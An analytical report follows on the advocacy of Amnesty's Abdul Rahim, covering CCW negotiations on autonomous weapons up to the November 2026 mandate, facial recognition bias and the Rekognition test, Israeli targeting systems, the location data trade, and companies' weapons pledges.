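For the CCW's annual meeting in November 2015, Abdul Rahim wrote an article for Amnesty's American section. It is undated, but the events it mentions fit that month. She asked for formal negotiations on a ban covering lethal and less-lethal weapons, on the battlefield and in policing. Most of her ten reasons repeat the legal and ethical case, but she added an argument about timing. She wrote that armed drones had proved hard to restrict once armies had them, and that it already seemed too late to abolish them. If states waited to see how autonomous weapons developed, she argued, companies and armies would invest in them and the weapons would spread. She noted that 2,587 people, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had signed an open letter from AI researchers calling for a ban. She thought it "ludicrous" that states had given the subject only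 two weeks of informal talks in Geneva.

Her argument about timing does not depend on what machines can do, and later events have supported it. By 2026, several of the states opposing binding rules had large military AI programmes to protect.

The campaign had hoped that states would set up a formal expert group in 2015 and agree in late 2016 on a mandate to negotiate a protocol. States did not open negotiations in 2015, and the CCW's review conference in late 2016, a larger meeting held about every five years, set up only the expert group. The group first met from 13 to 17 November 2017, and states then gave it ten days for 2018, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018).

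Amnesty had therefore gained the expert group it had been requesting since May 2014. But at least a dozen states and the rest of the campaign had asked for the same group in April 2015, and expert groups were already the CCW's usual way of handling new weapons. The public record shows that Amnesty asked early and repeatedly, but it can't show that states would have decided differently without Amnesty, let alone without Abdul Rahim. Evidence of that would have to come from the diplomats who made the decision.

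### August 2018

When the expert group met on 27 August 2018, Amnesty again quoted Abdul Rahim in a press release. NDTV reported her remarks and attributed them to a statement, but it is unclear from either text whether she attended the meeting. This seems to be the last session for which Amnesty used her as its spokesperson.

She warned of an arms race between world powers and called for "an ambitious mandate to address the numerous risks". She also repeated that states had largely overlooked policing. According to Amnesty International, most states at the previous session in April had supported new international law, and 26 wanted a total ban, including Austria, Brazil and Egypt. China wanted a protocol against the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development. France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United States and the UK opposed legally binding prohibitions. Firstpost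 noted that the need for consensus could be an obstacle.

Two weeks later the European Parliament called for negotiations on a binding ban, with 82 per cent voting in favour. The resolution did not bind the EU's governments, which decide their own positions in Geneva. France and Germany had proposed a non-binding political declaration, which states could have agreed on sooner than a treaty but could also have abandoned without breaking any law. In November 2018 the CCW states could have opened negotiations but again did not. By August 2019, 29 states supported a total ban.

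### From a total ban to bans and rules

In the August 2018 press release, Amnesty demanded both a total ban on fully autonomous weapons and binding standards to keep people at the centre of a weapon's "critical functions", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

Campaigners had long treated a ban and a requirement for meaningful human control as a single demand. Wareham said in 2015 that the ban would be a negative obligation and the requirement a positive one, but that "the result is the same". That is true only if the banned weapons are defined as those without meaningful human control. Amnesty's broader 2024 definition also covers a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and few people want to ban such guns. Campaigners therefore had to say which weapons to prohibit and how people should control the rest, for example by limiting what kinds of target a weapon may attack,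 where it may operate or for how long.

The language had changed by December 2021. In *Geneva*, a press release on that month's review conference, Amnesty International UK wrote of rules "regulating" autonomous weapons and counted 68 countries in favour of a legal instrument. Stop Killer Robots (2024) counted more than 120 countries that wanted to start negotiating a binding instrument, and by November 2026 its count was 130.

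These later figures count support for a binding instrument, so they do not show that support for a total ban more than quadrupled after 2019. A state can favour such an instrument while keeping its missile defences, and the term "instrument" leaves open how much the treaty would forbid. The new demand was easier to support, which probably explains part of the growth. The campaign stopped demanding a complete ban, which the main military powers had shown no sign of accepting, and sought a binding instrument that many more governments could discuss.

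### Deadlock in Geneva, votes in New York

The 2021 review conference failed to agree on any step towards new law, after opposition from Russia and the United States in particular. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority of using the consensus rule to hold the majority "hostage". Verity Coyle, who spoke for Amnesty this time, wanted committed states to start a process outside the CCW, as others had done for landmines and cluster munitions. The treaties on those weapons set a standard for many armies, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. An autonomous weapons treaty made in the same way might leave out the states with the most advanced weapons.

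States could also act through the UN General Assembly, where none has a veto. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to four and asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others. Amnesty's 2024 submission on policing responded to that request. A second resolution, in late 2024, opened informal talks in New York to states outside the CCW. In 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), 156 states voted for a third, which urged the expert group to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiation". These resolutions do not oblige states to negotiate, so the work returned to Geneva, where any one state could block it.

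Some states changed their positions. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. They included France, which had opposed a binding prohibition in 2018, and Germany. The UK did not join them, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. When asked in October 2024 whether they supported a treaty, British ministers had pointed to the work under way in the CCW. In May 2025 the UK helped lead a joint statement calling the CCW the "best opportunity" for progress.

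### The draft text and the decision of November 2026

The draft combined prohibitions with regulations. Human Rights Watch told an earlier session in 2026 that the prohibitions were weak because they largely restated the existing law of war. The organisation wanted explicit bans on weapons that target people and on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. It also asked the group to restore a deleted requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable and explainable to the people responsible for using it.

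By September 2026 the draft again included provisions on predictability and explainability. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty also welcomed its paragraph on human control and judgement. That paragraph would require a responsible chain of command to oversee the weapon, and would limit the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Only a person could change the targets or the mission, and it would have to be possible to switch the weapon off. These rules are much more specific than the phrase "meaningful human control", which France had found too vague in 2015.

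The draft did not explicitly mention policing. It referred to "applicable international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law). Docherty took this to include human rights law, but still asked for direct references to it and for a ban on weapons that target people. Even with both additions, the CCW would apply only to armed conflict, so a police force could buy a weapon that the army had to give up. Amnesty had asked delegates in May 2014 whether the CCW could deal with policing, and there was still no satisfactory answer.

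Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked states to approve a mandate to negotiate a protocol at the review conference that November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. When the conference opened, Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The campaign told Edwards that only about a dozen states opposed a binding instrument, among them the United States, Israel and Russia. Amnesty's case again came from a colleague of Abdul Rahim's former team, a programme director quoted in Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026) as saying that the weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat".

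On 21 November, a day later than planned, the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. The two-year deadline was therefore a gain for the other side. ABC News reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". States had agreed to draft rules, which they had refused to do in 2021, but any one of them can still block the result in 2028.

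## Documented uses of facial recognition, targeting software and social media platforms

### From personal data to targets

In *The right to life*, a December 2020 post for the Digital Freedom Fund, Abdul Rahim wrote that location data, images and online activity "may contribute" to the algorithms behind autonomous weapons. Engineers can use such data to train software to recognise a pattern, and an army can then run the software on data about a whole population to find the people who fit that pattern.

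Her example came from *USA* (Cox, 2020), an article on Vice's technology site Motherboard that described two ways the US military obtained location data from ordinary phone apps. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a product of the company Babel Street. A user draws a shape on a map, sees the devices Babel Street has data on in that area, and can follow a single device to see where else it has been. The military also obtained data through X-Mode, a company that collects location data from apps and sells access to it. The most popular app Motherboard examined was a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.

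Abdul Rahim wrote that the military bought the prayer app's data to support special forces missions. This conflates the two routes, because Cox linked those missions to Locate X, while the prayer app supplied data to X-Mode. Axios' *U.S. military buys app tracking data from private services* (2020) also conflated them, and noted that the purchases were legal. However, users' consent was limited. Cox found that a spirit-level app told its users the data would be used for advertising and research on traffic and crowds, and that some developers did not know who ultimately received it.

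None of this shows that anyone trained a weapon on the data. The nearest link is an Iowa Air National Guard unit that carries out Reaper drone strikes. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA*, the unit also bought Locate X and declined to say why.

In her 2019 chapter, Abdul Rahim argued more broadly that autonomous weapons could lead to more bulk data collection, since their makers would need masses of personal data to build profiles. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) develops this argument. The group disputes that more data makes targeting more accurate, because larger datasets also contain more noise and bias. It points out that EU data protection law and the EU's AI Act both exempt defence, so the main European safeguards do not apply where the consequences are gravest. But the group overstates its case when it treats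 personal data as central to autonomous weapons in general, since a ship's gun that shoots down missiles needs none. The argument does fit weapons that target people, which are the ones Amnesty most wants to prohibit.

### The Rekognition test

Abdul Rahim cited a test of Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition tool, to show how biased software might become lethal. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) built a database of 25,000 public arrest photos and searched it for the faces of all 535 members of Congress, using Amazon's default settings. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested (Snow, 2018, *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*).

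Of the 28 members of Congress the software wrongly matched, 11 (39 per cent) were people of colour, who made up only 20 per cent of Congress. If the errors had fallen on members at random, one would expect five or six, and a result this lopsided would come up less than 2 per cent of the time. The software wrongly matched about one in ten members of colour and one in 25 white members.

Rekognition scores how similar two faces are, and the user sets the minimum score that counts as a match. A higher minimum produces fewer false matches but misses more genuine ones. In a reply to the ACLU's criticism, reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), Amazon said that the default of 80 per cent suited general uses and that police should set 99 per cent. Amazon ran a test similar to the ACLU's at 99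 per cent, on a database more than 30 times larger, and misidentified no members of Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology*. It added that the ACLU's arrest photos might have skewed the results. If they included a disproportionate number of people of colour, members of colour would have had more potential lookalikes.

The cutoff does matter, as Amazon said, but the ACLU pointed out that a 2017 guide to searching arrest photos, which Amazon wrote with an Oregon county, set it at 85 per cent. Amazon's point about skewed photos is also weaker than it seems, because police searching their own arrest records would probably have the same problem.

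The technology has improved greatly since then. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reviews tests by NIST, the US standards institute. In March 2026 the best system for comparing two mugshots missed one genuine match in 500, with a cutoff that allowed one false match in a million. Accuracy falls quickly with worse pictures. A leading system missed about one match in 30 when comparing kiosk photos to visa photos, and surveillance footage is harder still.

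Facial recognition still produces more false matches for some racial groups than for others. In NIST's March 2025 results, the ten best systems produced false matches for West Africans about 23 times as often, on average, as for Eastern Europeans. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that such errors occur even with excellent photos, and that one cause is having too few faces from a group in the training data. The figure may exaggerate the gap, since cameras and labelling differ between countries, and the chief scientist of a leading company told the Federation that the difference in practice was a factor of about 1.5. Researchers agree that a gap exists but disagree about its size outside the laboratory.

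By March 2026, false facial recognition matches had led to at least nine known wrongful arrests in the United States, mostly of Black people. In one case, police arrested Christopher Gatlin based on a grainy photo of a hooded, partly hidden face, without corroborating evidence, and he spent 17 months in jail. The Federation warns that a human check is not enough, because the software is often better at the task than the person checking it and tends to fail on pictures that people also find hard. This is a problem for anyone who relies on meaningful human control, including Abdul Rahim, because an officer who can't tell when the software is wrong has little basis for overruling it.

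### The campaign for a ban

Amnesty opposes facial recognition as much for its effects on privacy and protest as for its errors, since better accuracy does not help a protester who wants to stay anonymous. After the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, Amnesty International USA's *As global protests continue, facial recognition technology must be banned* called for an end to police use of the technology for mass surveillance. Michael Kleinman, who directed its Silicon Valley Initiative, was the spokesperson. Biometric Update's *Amnesty pushes for ban on facial recognition use for mass surveillance* reported that the demand also covered development, production, sale and export. The demand did not cover uses such as unlocking one's own phone.

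In January 2021 Amnesty launched a global campaign, Ban the Scan, starting in New York, where police had used facial recognition 22,000 times since 2017, according to The Next Web's *Amnesty International calls for ban on facial recognition* (2021). Amnesty International's *Ban dangerous facial recognition technology that amplifies racist policing* (2021) describes the campaign's main case, that of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter organiser. In August 2020 dozens of officers came to Ingram's flat and threatened to break down the door. They accused him of assaulting an officer by shouting into a megaphone. A camera recorded one of them holding a facial recognition report that matched Ingram's face to an Instagram photo. The software had apparently found the right man, so the case supports a ban better than another misidentification would.

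Matt Mahmoudi, Amnesty's researcher on AI and human rights, spoke for the campaign at its launch. He led the effort, according to Haymarket Books' *Matt Mahmoudi*. Abdul Rahim, who led the programme's AI work, probably supervised some of the campaign work, but the launch release does not quote her.

By early 2022, volunteers had mapped more than 25,000 surveillance cameras in the city. Amnesty reported that people in areas with more police stop-and-frisk searches were more exposed to cameras. The map shows where police could obtain footage to run through the software, but not where they did so.

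In June 2021 more than 170 organisations joined the call for a ban (Amnesty International, 2021). Boston, Portland and San Francisco had already stopped their police from using the technology. Its use has spread elsewhere. Amnesty International's *Impact of Digital and AI-Assisted Surveillance on Assembly and Association Rights* (2026) still calls facial recognition "fundamentally incompatible with human rights", but describes it as increasingly commonplace and objects to a change in Hungarian law that lets police use it against Pride marches. In March 2026 Amnesty International UK urged the Scottish police to drop their plans for it.

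London's Metropolitan Police credit facial recognition cameras with 100 arrests, including that of a kidnapping suspect. Under the ban Amnesty proposes, they would have to find such people in other ways.

### Claims about Israel's systems

In her October 2025 interview with Levi, Abdul Rahim applied the same argument to Gaza. She called Israel's conduct there a genocide, as Amnesty had in December 2024. Israel denies committing genocide. She cited no sources for her claims about particular systems, but most correspond to published investigations.

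Abdul Rahim said that Israel uses the facial recognition systems Red Wolf and Blue Wolf widely in the West Bank and East Jerusalem, where they often restrict movement and enable detentions. In 2023, Amnesty documented Red Wolf at checkpoints in the West Bank city of Hebron. It scans people's faces as they arrive and checks them against a database that helps determine whether they may pass. Soldiers use Blue Wolf, a phone app, to photograph Palestinians and look them up. Her general claim holds, but she is imprecise about location, because the camera network Amnesty described in East Jerusalem is a separate system, Mabat 2000. The Israeli military said that it carries out necessary security operations while trying to limit disruption to Palestinians' daily lives, and would not discuss its capabilities.

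Abdul Rahim said the Israeli military systems Lavender and The Gospel analyse intercepted communications and other data to identify people or places as potential targets for killing. Lavender rates people, while The Gospel recommends buildings as targets. The account of Lavender comes from an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It said its systems were only tools for analysts, who must check each target independently.

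Neither system fires a weapon, and a person approves each strike, so neither is an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense. Under Abdul Rahim's definition, their status depends on whether that approval is meaningful. If the officers' account is accurate, it hardly is, because 20 seconds is too short to assess the evidence against a person. Lavender is closer to a filing system if the military's account is accurate. Anonymous testimony from six insiders is substantial evidence, but outsiders cannot check it against the military's records. Privacy International cites the investigation as a sign that more data can increase the number of targets without making their selection more precise.

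Abdul Rahim was accurate about Microsoft. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In September Microsoft said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It said its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

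Her next claim, that Amazon had "reportedly stepped in to fill the gap", is weaker. The Guardian's sources said only that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, and neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions. She also said that "all major tech companies" had been providing critical infrastructure, services or support to the Israeli military, naming Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Google and Amazon share Project Nimbus, a large cloud contract with the Israeli government, but the contract's existence doesn't show what the military does with it. Google has said that the contract is not aimed at sensitive or classified military work.

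Abdul Rahim said that Israeli companies test surveillance tools and weapons on Palestinians and then sell them to European police and border forces. She named no product or buyer. Amnesty has found that the Serbian authorities used phone-extraction tools from Cellebrite, an Israeli company, against activists, sometimes to install spyware. Cellebrite later cut off some of its Serbian customers. The case is evidence of a trade in intrusive tools, but it does not establish that their makers first tested them on Palestinians. Serbia is also outside the EU, and phone extraction is a different technology from checkpoint cameras.

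### Platforms and the surveillance-based business model

Abdul Rahim's team also worked on companies that have no part in choosing targets. Amnesty International's *Surveillance Giants* (2019) criticised what it called the surveillance-based business model of Google and Facebook. The companies offer free services, record what people do on them, build profiles of those people and sell advertisers access to them. They earn more the longer people stay, so they have a reason to promote whatever holds attention, including hatred.

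According to Gadgets 360, Facebook replied that its practices could not meaningfully be compared to involuntary government surveillance because people choose to sign up and the company discloses how it uses their data. Google also disputed the findings. Facebook had a point about coercion, since a company cannot arrest anyone. But information people hand over for a commercial purpose can reach an army through the location data trade, and few users could have knowingly agreed to that.

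In 2022 Amnesty's technology programme applied the criticism to Myanmar, where the army had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country in 2017. The programme found that Facebook's algorithms had amplified hatred against them beforehand. It traced the "root cause" to a business model of invasive surveillance and profiling, and called for compensation as well as regulation. Facebook had admitted in 2018 that it did too little to stop people using the platform to incite violence. The amplification is well documented, but it is harder to prove that the business model was the root cause, because Facebook also had very few moderators who could read Burmese, and a company with the same business model could have hired more.

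In late October 2023 Abdul Rahim, by then Director of Amnesty Tech, told Amnesty International UK that she was "extremely concerned by reports" of shadowbanning, the partial blocking or removal of posts, by social media companies against advocates of Palestinian rights. In the same statement she warned the companies not to broadcast hatred and violence. By 2025 she was saying that Meta had been "systematically removing or suppressing" Palestinian voices.

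There is a good deal of evidence of removals. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, recorded 411 cases of censorship in the first weeks of the war, and 598 of hate speech, incitement and other harassment. Human Rights Watch later reviewed 1,050 cases on Facebook and Instagram and found that all but one involved peaceful support for Palestinians. Meta denies deliberately suppressing any group. Both organisations relied on cases that users reported to them. Those cases can establish that wrongful removals were common, but not that Meta removed posts "systematically", because they cannot give the rate at which it removed comparable posts from other groups.

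Abdul Rahim calls Palestine a "litmus test" for the EU's Digital Services Act. The law could help with both complaints, because it requires platforms to act on illegal content, and to explain why they remove a post and let the user appeal. She sees the Digital Markets Act as a way to weaken the largest companies' dominance, since it forbids them to favour their own products and makes some of them open their services to competitors. She questioned whether the EU would enforce either law under pressure from Washington. Alia Al Ghussain, a colleague at Amnesty Tech, had similarly warned in Amnesty International's *EU* that the Digital Services Act would become a "paper tiger" without robust enforcement.

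The European Commission did enforce some of its rules on technology companies. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. In December 2025, two months after the interview, it issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, which US officials denounced. The X case concerned misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. It did not cover Palestinian posts or the recommendation systems that reward engagement, which Al Ghussain had wanted the Commission to tackle.

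### Google's weapons pledge

Abdul Rahim wants binding law partly because she distrusts companies' promises. In April 2018 about 3,100 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage and help identify potential targets. Google said it would let the contract lapse in 2019 and published principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In her chapter Abdul Rahim welcomed the protest as a sign of momentum, but argued that ethical principles had not held technology companies to account and that non-binding rules for weapons would also be inadequate.

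Google removed the commitment in February 2025, three months after Meta announced that it would allow the use of its AI for national security. Nearly 250 companies, including Google DeepMind, had signed a separate pledge not to take part in developing autonomous weapons. That pledge also had no means of enforcement.

Her prediction about Google was right, though the promise had some effect while it lasted. Google gave up a contract, and its employees could hold it to a published standard. Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir, and any single company's promise would have the same limit.

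The scope of Amazon's promise to suspend police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition software, is in dispute. The company announced a one-year suspension in June 2020 and extended it indefinitely in May 2021. When the FBI later confirmed that it used the software, Amazon said the suspension had only covered police forces conducting criminal investigations, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. Biometric Update reported that a former employee, Charles Forrest, has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold the technology to UK police. Amazon says it is keeping its promise. Amazon itself decides what that promise covers, whereas a court would interpret a law.
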